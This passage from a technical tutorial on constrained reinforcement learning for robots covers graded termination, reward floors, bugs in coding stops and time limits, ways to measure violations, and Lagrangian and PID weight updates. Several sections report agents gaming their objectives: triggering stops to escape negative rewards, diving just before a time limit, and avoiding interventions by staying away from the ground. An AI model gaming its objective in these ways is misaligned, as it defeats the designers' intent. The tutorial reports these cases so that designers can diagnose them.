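| Graded termination with p = 1.0 for every constraint | 0 | n/a |
| All reward ends at any violation | 0 | n/a |

The last two rows show what happens when training starts too tight. *CaT* suggests that the robot always broke some constraint at the beginning, so it received no reward to learn from. Grading didn't help when p was 1.0 throughout, so the low initial probabilities also matter. Sun and colleagues' simulated walkers did learn with abrupt stops, but they mainly had to stay upright, not satisfy dozens of limits at once.

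The comparison with N-P3O is harder to interpret because the researchers wrote their own version of it and turned two of the style constraints into rewards. They made that change because the method learned poorly otherwise.

They then ran the trained policies on the real robot, with 40 attempts per obstacle. One version was rewarded for following speed commands, and in the other, failing to follow them counted as a constraint violation.

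| Obstacle | Success, task as reward | Time over torque limit | Success, task as constraint | Time over torque limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| Platform as high as the robot's body | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |

In the first version, the robot often would not climb the stairs sideways. Turning the task into a constraint fixed much of that, but the robot exceeded its torque limit more than three times as often on average. The maximum in the formula may be one reason. While the robot is failing to follow a command, a torque violation smaller than the command violation doesn't increase δ, so it adds no penalty.

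The style rules, such as keeping the body level, applied only on flat ground. In a third version they applied everywhere, and average success fell to 34.4%, while the robot exceeded the torque limit 3.7% of the time. The rules conflicted with the task because a robot can't climb onto a platform without tilting.

### What a soft limit still allows

Under graded termination, an agent will still violate a soft constraint if it gains enough reward by doing so. Suppose the warehouse robot can earn 0.6 per step by complying, which is worth 60 at γ = 0.99. A violation with δ = 0.25 loses it about a quarter of that, or 15, so it will accept one that gains more. It will also accept a permanent violation that raises its reward to 1 per step if δ stays below about 0.7%. With p = 0.25 and m = 50 cm, this means it can drive about 1.3 cm past the tape all the time. The scale m would normally shrink to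 match such small violations, but it follows the largest violation in a batch. In a batch of thousands of simulated robots, a few with large violations can keep m high for all the others.

Two studies of a simulated robot on the Moon show how much the remaining violations depend on the task. In both, a four-legged robot with an arm has to bring its gripper to a given position and angle. *Autonomous Legged Mobile Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2025) placed the targets within 1.2 metres. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues, 2026) placed them up to 2.5 metres ahead. Both studies used 10-second episodes, limited the robot's speed to 0.25 metres per second, and raised p for this limit from 0.05 to 0.25 over the first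 60% of training.

The robot in the first study exceeded the speed limit 0.08% of the time, and the robot in the second 11.58% of the time. The studies also differed in their rewards and terrain, but the distance to the targets is a likely cause. At the limit of 0.25 metres per second, a robot covers 2.5 metres in 10 seconds, so it can reach the furthest targets in time only by moving at that speed throughout. The later paper gives this explanation, and describes soft constraints as strong preferences with limited pressure behind them.

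The speed limit still had an effect. A policy trained without it exceeded 0.25 metres per second 21.79% of the time. A policy trained without any soft constraints exceeded the knee torque limit 13.92% of the time, compared with 0.006% for the full set. Neither study found any hard constraint violations in its main test, which ran for 4,096 episodes in the first and 5,000 in the second. The hard constraints had p = 1.0 from the start. This didn't prevent learning as it had on Solo-12, probably because they covered only a few events, such as falls and collisions, that a robot can mostly avoid early in training.

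### Why penalties misfire when a stop scales the reward

Multiplying a reward by 1 − δ hurts the agent only if the reward is positive. Suppose one step has a task reward of 1 and an energy penalty of 3, for a total of −2. A violation with δ = 0.5 changes this to −1, so the agent does better on that step by breaking the constraint. Breaking the constraint to shrink negative rewards is a partial version of ending the episode on purpose to escape them.

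The problem is especially bad for energy use, because a motor that exceeds its torque and speed limits also draws more power. The energy penalty therefore shrinks just when the robot is using the most energy. When δ = 1, the penalty disappears, and using even more power doesn't reduce the reward any further.

The first lunar study avoided this by rewarding low power use instead of penalising high power use. In the second, Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues make it a rule that every reward term should be non-negative. They replace a penalty on an unwanted quantity ψ with a bonus of e^(−ψ/μ), where μ is a constant. The bonus falls from 1 towards 0 as ψ increases from zero, so a violation can only reduce what the agent receives.

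Requiring every reward term to be non-negative is stricter than necessary. A violation removes a share δ of the sum of this step's reward and the discounted future reward, so it lowers the agent's return whenever that sum is positive. For example, if this step's reward is −2 and the robot expects a discounted future reward of 59.4, the sum is 57.4, and a violation with δ = 0.5 loses half of it. But an untrained agent may expect so little future reward that the sum is negative, and it could then learn to break the constraint before it learns the task. Non-negative terms remove that risk, as does adding a large enough constant to the total reward if the penalties have a known maximum.

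### One limit across several phases

The automatic scale m causes trouble when a task has phases with very different violations. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Belmonte-Baeza, Redondo-Verdú and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a simulated spacecraft that removes debris from orbit. The spacecraft approaches a tumbling object, presses a flat disc against each of two opposite sides, and uses friction to stop the rotation.

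While it holds the object, its body should drift at no more than 0.01 metres per second. But it approaches at about 0.1 metres per second, which exceeds that limit by 0.09. If one constraint covers the whole task, m settles near 0.09. An excess of 0.01 during the capture is then only 11% of m. With p = 0.25, that gives a δ of about 0.03, so the limit is barely enforced in the phase it was meant for.

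The constraint is split in two. A loose limit of 0.08 metres per second always applies, and a tight limit of 0.01 metres per second applies only while the discs touch the object. Outside contact, the tight constraint's violation is exactly zero, so its scale reflects only the capture phase. The same drift then gives a δ of about 0.5. Raising p from 0.25 to 0.5 accounts for a factor of two in this increase, and the separate scale accounts for the remaining factor of about nine.

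With the split constraints, the spacecraft succeeded in 99.5% of 1,000 trials. A version trained with a single constraint, whose limit switched from 0.08 to 0.01 on contact, succeeded in 23.8%. That version usually gripped and held the object but didn't become still enough. The gap supports using separate scales, but dilution may not explain all of it. The single constraint already had the loose limit during the approach, so the violations there should have been smaller than in the 0.09 calculation.

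They also switched off the limits on the debris's motion until the spacecraft touched it. The debris can start out tumbling at 0.43 radians per second, against a limit of 0.02, and the spacecraft can't slow it without contact. If that limit applied from the start, the agent would lose reward on every step of the approach whatever it did, so a constraint should apply only when the agent can affect whether it is met.

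### Which constrained problem this solves

*CaT* shows that graded termination can work, but it doesn't establish exactly what the trained agent is optimising. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz et al., 2026) addresses this by treating 1 − δ as the probability of surviving the step. In the paper's experiments, the agent survives a step with total cost c with probability e^(−βc), where β sets the constraint's severity. At β = 0.2, the agent has an 82% chance of surviving a step with a cost of 1, and a 37% chance of surviving several steps with a total cost of 5.

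They then imagine checking on the agent at a random time T, which falls on step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, T is 99 on average. Let S be the probability that the agent has survived every step up to and including T. The constrained problem is to maximise the expected reward at time T, counting it as zero if the agent hasn't survived, subject to S ≥ ρ for a chosen ρ.

Write J(r) for that expected reward. If the designer adds a constant κ to the reward on every step, the agent receives it at time T only if it has survived, so

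J(r + κ) = J(r) + κS

Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change which policy is best in a task that never ends. Here the task can end, so the constant acts as a bonus for survival. Raising the minimum reward therefore means raising κ, which is exactly the weight on the survival constraint. A fixed κ produces the best policy for whatever survival level that policy reaches, so a designer who wants a particular survival level ρ has to adjust κ during training.

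The identity also leads to the earlier bound on stops. A policy that never incurs a cost has S = 1. If J* and S* are the expected task reward and survival probability of the best policy with the bonus, and J_c is the compliant policy's expected task reward, then J* + κS* ≥ J_c + κ, which means

1 − S* ≤ (J* − J_c)/κ

For the warehouse robot, J is at most 1 and J_c is 0.6, so κ = 40 limits the chance of not surviving to 1%. This is the same as before, because a bonus of 40 per step adds up to a discounted total of 4,000 at γ = 0.99. Without a bonus, the robot loses only the 60 it could have earned, and the bound is far too weak to be useful. But a bonus of 40 times the largest task reward could make it hard for the agent to detect differences in the task reward.

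### Survival in simulated humans

Milosevic and colleagues tested the method on three simulated human bodies with 18, 22 and 90 muscles. The bodies had to walk with little effort while staying within limits on speed, joint torque, muscle use and the force of each footstep. The reward was 1 minus the effort. The 1 already acted as a survival bonus, so they added no other.

They raised β from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million of 100 million training steps. Changing β changes the constraint, so they call this a training curriculum rather than a way of enforcing a fixed constraint. In a simpler test on the 22-muscle body, removing the ramp or fixing β anywhere from 0.05 to 1.0 mainly affected early training. The schedule may matter less here than for Solo-12 because e^(−βc) never reaches zero, so even a bad step leaves the agent some reward to learn from.

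The main algorithm, VT-MPO, keeps the simulation running after a virtual stop and only reduces the reward. The researchers compared it with EWA, an existing method that adjusts the penalty on effort during training. They measured how much of the walking cycle fell within the normal range of human movement.

| Body | VT-MPO | EWA |
|---|---|---|
| 18 muscles | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| 22 muscles | 70.1% | 69.3% |
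| 90 muscles | 62.9% | 64.6% |

The results are about equal. On the largest body, VT-MPO reached its best score after 21 million steps and EWA after 90 million, and VT-MPO trained more steadily. Each best score is the highest average over three runs at any point in training, so the number of steps needed to reach it could vary considerably if the experiment were repeated. The scores measure how natural the walking looks rather than how well it respects the limits.

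A second algorithm, AS-SAC, treats a virtual stop as the end of decision-making. Many learning algorithms also reward or penalise the policy for how it spreads its choices between actions. AS-SAC stops counting this after a virtual stop, while VT-MPO continues to count it. In its best runs, AS-SAC reached nearly 90% on the smallest body, but its results varied more between runs.

### When survival says little about total cost

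A high chance of survival doesn't guarantee a low average cost. Milosevic and colleagues prove that even with two states and two actions, S can stay fixed while the expected cost grows without limit.

The 95-and-5 robot shows how this can happen. Suppose that by time T its total cost is zero in about 95% of runs and M in the rest, with β = 0.2. If M = 20, survival in the bad runs is below 2%, so S is about 0.95 and the average cost is about 1. If M = 1,000, S is still about 0.95, but the average cost is about 50. After the first 20 units of cost, further violations barely reduce the agent's reward because it has almost none left to lose.

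This is a problem for virtual stops in particular, because a real stop at the first violation would limit M to the cost of one step. A designer who needs that limit could train with graded stops first and switch to real stops later.

Survival does determine the average cost in the special case where the total cost at time T follows an exponential distribution. The average cost is then at most d exactly when S is at least 1/(1 + βd). With β = 0.2 and d = 25, S must be at least 1/6.

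Milosevic and colleagues used this to predict where their method would work in eight Safety Gymnasium tasks with a limit of 25 on average cost. Two running tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah, came closest to the special case. Over all eight tasks, VT-MPO balanced reward and cost best among the methods they tested. In CarButton, where the special case doesn't hold, AS-SAC with a fixed β either exceeded the cost limit or earned very little reward.

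The results on PointGoal were less clear. Neither algorithm met the limit after 1 million steps, but AS-SAC reached an average cost of 23.3 after 3 million. The standard deviation was 11.4, so some runs were probably still over the limit of 25. For a limit on total cost, such as a fuel budget, tracking the budget directly is safer.

### A soft range inside a hard one

A constraint can also have two limits, with a small penalty for crossing the first and the end of the episode for crossing the second. *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulated cooling plant that supports both. Violating a hard constraint ends the episode, while soft constraints can add terms to the reward. The agent also observes any violation. A designer could, for example, penalise the agent slightly when the water is outside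 44–50°F and end the episode when it is outside 40–55°F.

Their experiments show why a warning before the episode ends might help. Three learning algorithms learned to choose the number of chillers when no choice ended the episode. When choosing 0 or 3 chillers ended it, and the water also had to stay within a temperature range, only one algorithm learned the best policy. The second task was harder in other ways too, so ending the episode may not be the only reason the other two didn't.

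For the warehouse robot, the soft range could be a 30 cm strip outside the tape, with a penalty of 0.2 per step. The robot can then learn that it is too close to the tape before it crosses and loses the rest of the episode. The strip also gives it room for error. If the robot's position varies around its intended path with a standard deviation of 10 cm, aiming to pass 5 cm from the tape puts it over the tape 31% of the time. Aiming to pass 30 cm away reduces this to about 0.1%. The motor controllers of Traue and colleagues lacked such a margin.

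The soft penalty must not end the episode by itself. With a per-step floor of 0, a robot that waits in the strip and earns nothing would score −0.2 and end the episode. At λ = 5, violating steps score −4 or less, so the designer can set the floor anywhere above −4 and up to −0.2. The designer can also compare the floor with the reward before subtracting the soft penalty. With graded termination, the designer should instead give the robot a bonus of 0.2 for staying out of the strip, so that the reward never becomes negative.

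The debris-removal spacecraft was also trained with a limit stricter than the real one, which in this case is physical. Its thrusters can produce 10 newtons along each axis, but the training limit was 5, and the trained policy exceeded that limit on only 0.12% of steps. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues also trained the policy to slow the debris to 0.02 radians per second but counted a trial as successful at 0.03. The policy could therefore violate a training limit slightly and still meet the actual requirement.

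## Checking that the constraint holds

The training code is the first thing to check, because a mistake there can cancel the deterrent without causing an error message.

### Stops and time limits in the code

Many algorithms learn by moving their estimate of a step's value towards a target:

y = r + γ(1 − d)V(s′)

Here r is the reward for the step, and V(s′) is the current estimate of the reward still to come from the next state s′. The value of d is 1 if the episode has terminated and 0 if it continues or a time limit has truncated it. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues recommend this treatment of truncation in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

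Suppose the warehouse robot earns 0.6 per step by complying, so V is 60 at γ = 0.99. If it enters the marked area, it earns a task reward of 1 on that step and triggers the stop. We assume there is no penalty, to isolate the effect of the stop.

| What happens on the step | Correct target | Target if the code confuses stops and time limits |
|---|---|---|
| The robot complies and the episode continues | 0.6 + 59.4 = 60 | 60 |
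| The robot enters the area and triggers the stop | 1 | 1 + 59.4 = 60.4 |
| The robot complies and the time limit interrupts it | 0.6 + 59.4 = 60 | 0.6 |

The robot loses 59 by entering the area under the correct target, but gains 0.4 under the confused one. A penalty of 5 would lower the confused target to 55.4, but then only the penalty would deter the robot, not the end of the episode. More training may not fix the estimate, because no episode continues from s′ to give the agent the experience that would correct it.

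The opposite mistake also weakens the deterrent. If the code treats a 100-step time limit as a termination and the robot's observations don't include the time, one update in a hundred leaves out future reward. The value estimate then settles at 0.6/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 30, which halves the estimated loss from a real termination. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), keeping the future value at time limits raised the total reward of simulated walking robots by about 10% to 20%.

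If the robot's work really ends after 100 steps, the time limit is part of the task, and d should also be 1 at the time limit. Pardo and colleagues add that the agent then needs to observe how much time is left.

Gymnasium, a widely used library of training environments, has separate flags for the two cases, "terminated" and "truncated", while its predecessor had a single "done" flag. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* reports that only one of the top four tutorials in a Google search for "DQN tutorial" in July 2022 handled the difference correctly. Code that uses the old flag sets the future value to zero in both cases, so it gets stops right but time limits wrong. If the environment reports its stops as truncations, correcting that code can remove the deterrent.

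It is easy to mistake crossing the tape on the warehouse floor for a truncation, because the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of one. If the stop is supposed to deter the agent, the environment should set "terminated" to true.

Published pseudocode can also omit the factor (1 − d). The pseudocode that Sun and colleagues published for their early-terminated problem ends the episode at a violation, but its learning target is r + γQ, where Q is the estimated value of the next state and action. Their experiments probably included the factor, since they built on existing TD3 code. Someone who followed the pseudocode literally would penalize the agent 10 for stepping into the lava but still credit it with the rewards beyond the lava, which are 30 for each step on the target.

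*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short test that checks whether the target equals the immediate reward on every terminal step. The test passes if a batch has no terminal steps, so it would miss a stop that the environment had recorded as a truncation. A safer test starts from the cost log, finds every step that triggered a stop, and compares the target with the reward on those steps. (With graded termination, the factor to check is 1 − δ.)

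*SAFTER* (2026), which trains robots to move around obstacles, shows a correct setup. It removes the future value after a collision or fall but keeps it at a time limit. At a time limit, it also stores the last observation before the reset, because otherwise the code could take V(s′) from the first state of the next episode.

### What to measure

The designer should log the raw cost separately from the penalised reward. With λ = 5, a penalised return of 55 could mean a task reward of 55 and no violations, or a task reward of 80 and five violations. For this reason, Ray, Achiam and Amodei object in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* to safety criteria based only on return, including a minimum return. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, reports cost separately from reward at every step.

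The number of violations per step is misleading when episodes can end early. Suppose an episode ends when a robot enters the forbidden area. One robot enters on its first step in half of its episodes and completes 100 clean steps in the rest. Another enters on the hundredth step of every episode. Both have about one violation per 100 steps, but the first breaks the constraint in 50% of episodes and the second in 100%. *MetaAct* (2026) found this problem with language-model agents in a simulated environment. Agents without constraints often made an error that ended the episode within a step or two, and took only 220 actions in 20 episodes, compared with 625 for the constrained agents. The paper therefore uses the share of episodes with a violation as its main measure.

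That share doesn't show how bad the violations are. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes in Safety Gymnasium, where the budget was 25. In one navigation task, agents trained with CPO had an average cost of 19, within the budget, but their worst episodes averaged 139. In a box-pushing task, the paper's own method averaged 20 overall and 204 in the worst tenth. Those worst episodes alone add about 20 to the overall average, so they account for nearly all of the cost. For a limit that applies to every episode, even the average of the worst tenth is too lenient, so the designer should also report the single worst episode.

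A comparison of methods can also depend on whether it measures the frequency or the severity of violations. In one test from *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one method exceeded its budget in 18% of episodes and another in 36%. Both had an average excess of about 2.2, because the first method's violations were twice as large. A designer who wants to avoid violations of any size would prefer the first method, while one who cares about total damage would have no preference.

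It's worth checking how a chart treats outliers before trusting it. OmniSafe, a library of safe-learning algorithms, compares the distribution of costs during training, but its charts leave out data points more than three standard deviations from the mean. Omitting these points makes the charts easier to read but can remove the episodes that matter for a hard constraint.

If training happens on the real floor, violations during training count too. Ray and colleagues recommend measuring them by dividing the total cost of training by the total number of steps. They acknowledge that this average can hide a bad start in a long run, and that a run with wild swings can score the same as a steady one. *CRAX* (2026) instead measures how far the cost exceeds its budget, averaged over training. P3O, a penalty-based method, learned fastest on average but had the highest excess on seven of eight tasks.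 On one task, its average excess was larger than the budget itself. *CRAX* notes that a small gap between methods at the end of training can hide large differences earlier in training.

A low cost can also mean that the agent has stopped doing the task. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), a new method reduced violations on the hardest level of a driving simulator, but 29% of its episodes had no cost and very little return, compared with 5% for the standard method. Some of the improvement may have come from cars that hardly moved. Similarly, in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, a simulated lunar lander avoided emergency stops by staying away from the ground. Tetteh and Fleming suggest reporting how often safe episodes occur and how much return they earn. In one button-pressing task, some of their agent's safe episodes had high returns, but only 7% of its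 episodes were safe.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose the trained robot completes n episodes without a violation. If its true chance of a violation is p per episode and the episodes are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Any p above 3/n would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is an upper limit with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that never appear in a drug trial, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

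| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the chance of a violation per episode |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% |

A test of 100 episodes is common, and is the default in *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026). Even if the robot completes all 100 without a violation, its true violation rate could still be 3%. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues found no hard violations in 5,000 episodes, which supports an upper limit of 0.06% on the rate. Whether that is low enough depends on how many episodes the robot will run in use. At a rate of 0.1%, ten robots that each complete 100 episodes a day could have one violation a day.

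One violation raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Retraining the robot after a violation produces a new policy, so the designer can't count the earlier clean episodes when testing again.

The episodes also have to be independent. If the simulator and the policy are both deterministic, running the same starting position 3,000 times counts as only one test. The limit also applies to one trained policy rather than to the method that produced it. Tetteh and Fleming trained their method five times on a walking task, and only four of the five policies kept their worst episodes within the budget. Most of their results come from three training runs. Even if all three pass, the method could still fail up to 63% of the time, by the exact formula with n = 3.

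*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly a trial looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a report of none. The same question applies to a robot's cost sensor. If the sensor misses half of all violations, 3,000 episodes with none recorded support an upper limit of 0.2% on the violation rate, not 0.1%.

The rule fails when conditions change, because p in the test then differs from p in use. Suppose the floor is wet in 1% of the robot's real episodes, and the robot slides into the area in half of those. Then p in use is at least 0.5%, but no number of tests on a dry floor would reveal it. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) found that policies for simulated diabetes treatment that met their constraints in training frequently violated safety requirements on patients who weren't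 included in training.

The designer can test each foreseeable condition separately, with its own n. If conditions change while the robot is working, it also helps to check the period just after each change. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports the violation rate in the first 1,000 steps after a change and the highest rate in any 1,000 consecutive steps, both of which an overall average could hide. These checks don't cover conditions that nobody foresaw.

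### Testing with the stop removed

The stop is usually part of the training environment, so it may not exist when the robot starts work. The robot then keeps going after its first violation, possibly into situations it has never experienced. *ReBound* (2026) shows that when collisions end the episode, the agent's value estimates cover only the reward up to the first collision. These estimates give the agent no reason to leave the marked area rather than stay in it.

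While the stop is on, every episode with a violation has a cost of exactly 1, so robots that would behave very differently after a violation can have the same average cost. Suppose two robots each enter the area in 0.1% of episodes, and without the stop, one would leave after a single step and the other would stay for 80. Both average 0.001 per episode with the stop on, but the second averages 0.08 with it off.

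The designer should therefore repeat the test with the stop off and record how many further steps each violation leads to. At a rate of 0.1%, 3,000 episodes would produce only about three violations to study, so it's more efficient to start some episodes with the robot already inside the area. Violations may continue for much of an episode, as they did in the worst episodes when Tetteh and Fleming plotted cost over time in their navigation tasks.

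An agent that observes its remaining budget needs an extra check. If its episodes always stopped before the budget fell below zero, the agent has never observed a negative budget, and its behaviour could change unpredictably when it does.

It's useful to test the policy both with and without the emergency stop. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* measures success without the stop, then turns it on to measure how often it is needed. The test should also use the policy as it will be deployed. Many researchers test only the policy's preferred action in each state, which removes the random variation it had in training. If the deployed robot keeps that variation, a test without it can miss violations.

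### If the stop stays in place

In a simulator, a stop takes no time and the robot reappears at its starting point, but a real robot has to brake. At 1.5 metres per second, with a deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, it travels another 1.1 metres. A sensor delay of 0.2 seconds adds 0.3 metres. A stop that triggers at the tape therefore leaves the robot about 1.4 metres inside the area. The designer could move the trigger 1.4 metres outside the tape, but should then train the robot with the trigger there, because it may have learned routes that pass closer to the tape.

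Standing still isn't always safe. A walking robot that loses power falls over, and a warehouse robot that halts in a doorway can block an exit. Someone also has to restart a stopped robot, so ten robots that stop once a day in total need a person on call. The designer has to decide whether the robot should halt, back out or hand over to a person, and then test the whole sequence, including what happens to the parcel it was carrying.

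### Symptoms, causes and tests

When return rises and episodes get shorter, the robot may just be finishing its work sooner. The log should record whether each episode ended in success, a stop or a time limit.

The check should also record when the first violation occurred. If the risk were the same on every step, first violations would be slightly more common early on, because episodes stop at the first violation and fewer reach the later steps. A cluster at the end therefore suggests that the agent is responding to the time limit. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot that could see how much time it had left. It learned to dive forward just before the end, which increased its distance, and the episode was over before the fall mattered. Running the episode past its usual limit would expose this behavior.

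| Symptom | Likely cause | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Short episodes with rising return | The agent triggers stops on purpose to avoid negative rewards | Compare the return from an immediate stop with the return of a simple policy that complies |
| Zero return from the start | The floor is too tight for an untrained agent, or stops compliant steps too | Run a simple compliant policy. If it triggers stops, lower the floor. If it doesn't, start training with a looser floor |
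| Violations bunched at the end | A late stop removes little future reward | Lengthen the episode and see whether the cluster moves, then add a one-off charge and see whether it shrinks |
| Violations rising with reward | The agent gains more from violations than it expects to lose from stops | Double the charge for a stop. Violations and task reward should both fall |
| As many violations as in training without a stop | The code keeps the future value after a stop | Compare the learning target with the reward on every step that triggered a stop |

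## Comparing with Lagrangian methods

A reward floor leaves the designer to choose the penalty weight. Lagrangian methods learn the weight during training. The designer states a limit d on average cost, and training searches for the weight at which the best policy meets it. The name comes from the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

where R(π) is the average return of policy π and C(π) is its average total cost per episode. While λ is fixed, λd is a constant, so the policy with the highest Lagrangian is also the one with the highest penalised return. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current weight and changing the weight:

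λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − d))

Here η is a step size. The weight rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

### Three updates on the warehouse robot

The robot from the earlier example has two routes. Going round the marked area gives a return of 60 at no cost, and cutting through gives a return of 80 at a cost of 20. The average cost may be at most 1. Suppose η is 0.05 and the robot finds its best policy before each change of weight.

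| Update | Weight | Best policy | Average cost | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Always cut through | 20 | 0 + 0.05 × 19 = 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | Always cut through | 20 | 0.95 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.90 | Always go round | 0 | 1.90 − 0.05 × 1 = 1.85 |

The weight then falls by 0.05 per update. After 18 more updates it reaches 0.95, the robot cuts through again, and the weight jumps back to 1.90. The robot cuts through under one policy in 20, so its average cost over the cycle is 1, although each policy costs either 0 or 20.

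The average comes out right because each update adds at least η(C − d) to the weight. After K updates, therefore,

(C₁ + … + C_K)/K ≤ d + (λ_K − λ₀)/(ηK)

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ_K the weight after K updates. If the weight stays bounded, the last term shrinks to zero. The robot's weight never exceeds 1.90, so its average cost over 1,000 updates is at most 1.04. But a designer who stops training at the wrong moment deploys a robot that always cuts through. It would be safer to keep the last 20 policies and pick one at random for each episode.

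### What the method guarantees

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, brought this loop to deep reinforcement learning by using standard algorithms to train on the penalised reward. They prove that, under certain conditions, training converges to a policy that meets the limit. The step sizes must shrink, and the weight's step size must shrink faster than the policy's, so that the policy can settle between changes to the weight. Every policy at a local minimum of the cost must also meet the limit, because otherwise training could get stuck at a policy that violates it, however large the weight. Even under these conditions, the final policy may not be the best one that meets the limit.

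The guarantee covers only the average cost after training has converged. It doesn't cover individual episodes, so the 95-and-5 robot would count as a success. It also doesn't cover training, when the robot's first two policies cut through every time, whereas a real stop applies from the first episode.

How well the loop settles depends on the task. *MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) trains a simulated tutor that can choose between useful lessons and an engaging action that teaches nothing. When each episode was a single choice, the weight settled and the tutor almost never chose the useless action. In a task with five steps and five concepts, it still chose that action about 30% of the time after 200,000 episodes, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across ten seeds. The limits may have allowed some of these choices, but a spread that wide means the runs ended with very different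 policies.

### Oscillation and how to damp it

The robot's weight overshoots because it is a running sum of past excess costs. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) identify this as integral control, a term from control engineering. It reacts late, and the sum stays high long after the cost has come down. A smaller step size reduces the swings but prolongs the early violations. At η = 0.005, the robot cuts through with 11 policies in a row, instead of two, before the weight passes 1.

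Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, add a term for the current excess and a term for its rate of change. If e is the latest average cost minus the limit, the weight becomes

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · (sum of all e so far) + K_D · (change in e))

Suppose the limit is 1, the sum is 20, and the average cost rises from 4 to 10, so e rises from 3 to 9. With K_P = 0.1, K_I = 0.05 and K_D = 0.1, the weight is 0.9 + 1.0 + 0.6 = 2.5, while the sum alone would give 1.0. When the cost returns to the limit, the first term immediately becomes 0.

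Mingxu Zhang and colleagues go further. Their method, ADRC, also estimates how the cost is drifting for reasons other than the weight, and corrects for it. It starts with a target equal to the current cost and lowers it smoothly to the real limit, much as a designer might tighten a reward floor in stages. They measured how often agents exceeded the limit during training on two simulated driving tasks. These are four of their eight comparisons:

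| Algorithm and task | Plain update | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing a box | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| TRPO, pushing a box | 55% | 45% | 29% |
| TRPO, driving to goals | 64% | 49% | 34% |
| TD3, driving to goals | 75% | 73% | 71% |

ADRC had the lowest rate in all eight, and PID beat the plain update in seven. But even the lowest rate was 29%, so none of these methods comes close to making the constraint hard during training. In a separate test with PPO, removing the gradual target raised ADRC's rate from 33% to 65%, which suggests much of the benefit comes from tightening the target slowly.

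Sootla and colleagues had less success with PID, finding no significant difference from the plain update even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, the cost that only 1% of training episodes exceeded was 64 with the plain update, 83 with PID and 68 with no constraint at all. It was 0 with Sauté RL, which shows the agent its remaining budget, and the agent did the task about equally well. When the limit applies to every episode, showing the agent its remaining budget seems to matter much more than using a better rule to update the weight.

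Another remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, also subtracts (ρ/2)(C − d)² when the cost is over the limit. With a squared penalty alone, the average cost settles above the limit, as the earlier example with two routes showed, but the learned weight λ removes the excess. With ρ = 0.5 and λ = 0, the robot's best policy has an average cost of 3. The update then raises λ to 0 + 0.5 × (3 − 1) = 1, and at that weight the best policy has an average cost of exactly 1. The robot now cuts through in 5% of episodes under a single policy, with no cycle. Real tasks need more than one update, because their extra reward isn't proportional to cost.

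A large weight λ can also destabilise the policy updates, so PID methods, and later ADRC, divide the penalised return by 1 + λ. This leaves the best policy unchanged. At λ = 99, the algorithm maximises 1% of the return minus 99% of the cost, instead of the return minus 99 times the cost.

### A weight for each state

A single weight penalises a unit of cost equally in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this usually makes agents too cautious where they are safe and too careless where they aren't. A neural network can instead give each state its own weight. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) explains that the ideal weight is zero where the agent is safe, finite on the boundary, and infinite where the agent can no longer comply. In practice, any weight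 above a chosen threshold counts as infinite.

For the warehouse robot, the weight would be zero in an open aisle and high beside the tape. But raising a network's output in one state also raises it in similar states, so the robot may start to avoid safe aisles nearby. Once the robot stops visiting the tape, the network can also lose the high weight it had learned there. Both effects make the oscillation worse. Jiaming Zhang and colleagues add a squared penalty, calculate a target weight for each state, and train the network to reproduce it. For convergence with per-state weights, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) requires the value estimates to update fastest, the policy more slowly, and the weights slowest.

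### Fixed penalties and barriers

P3O avoids the oscillation by replacing the learned weight with a fixed one that the designer has to choose. It applies this weight to the kinked penalty described earlier.

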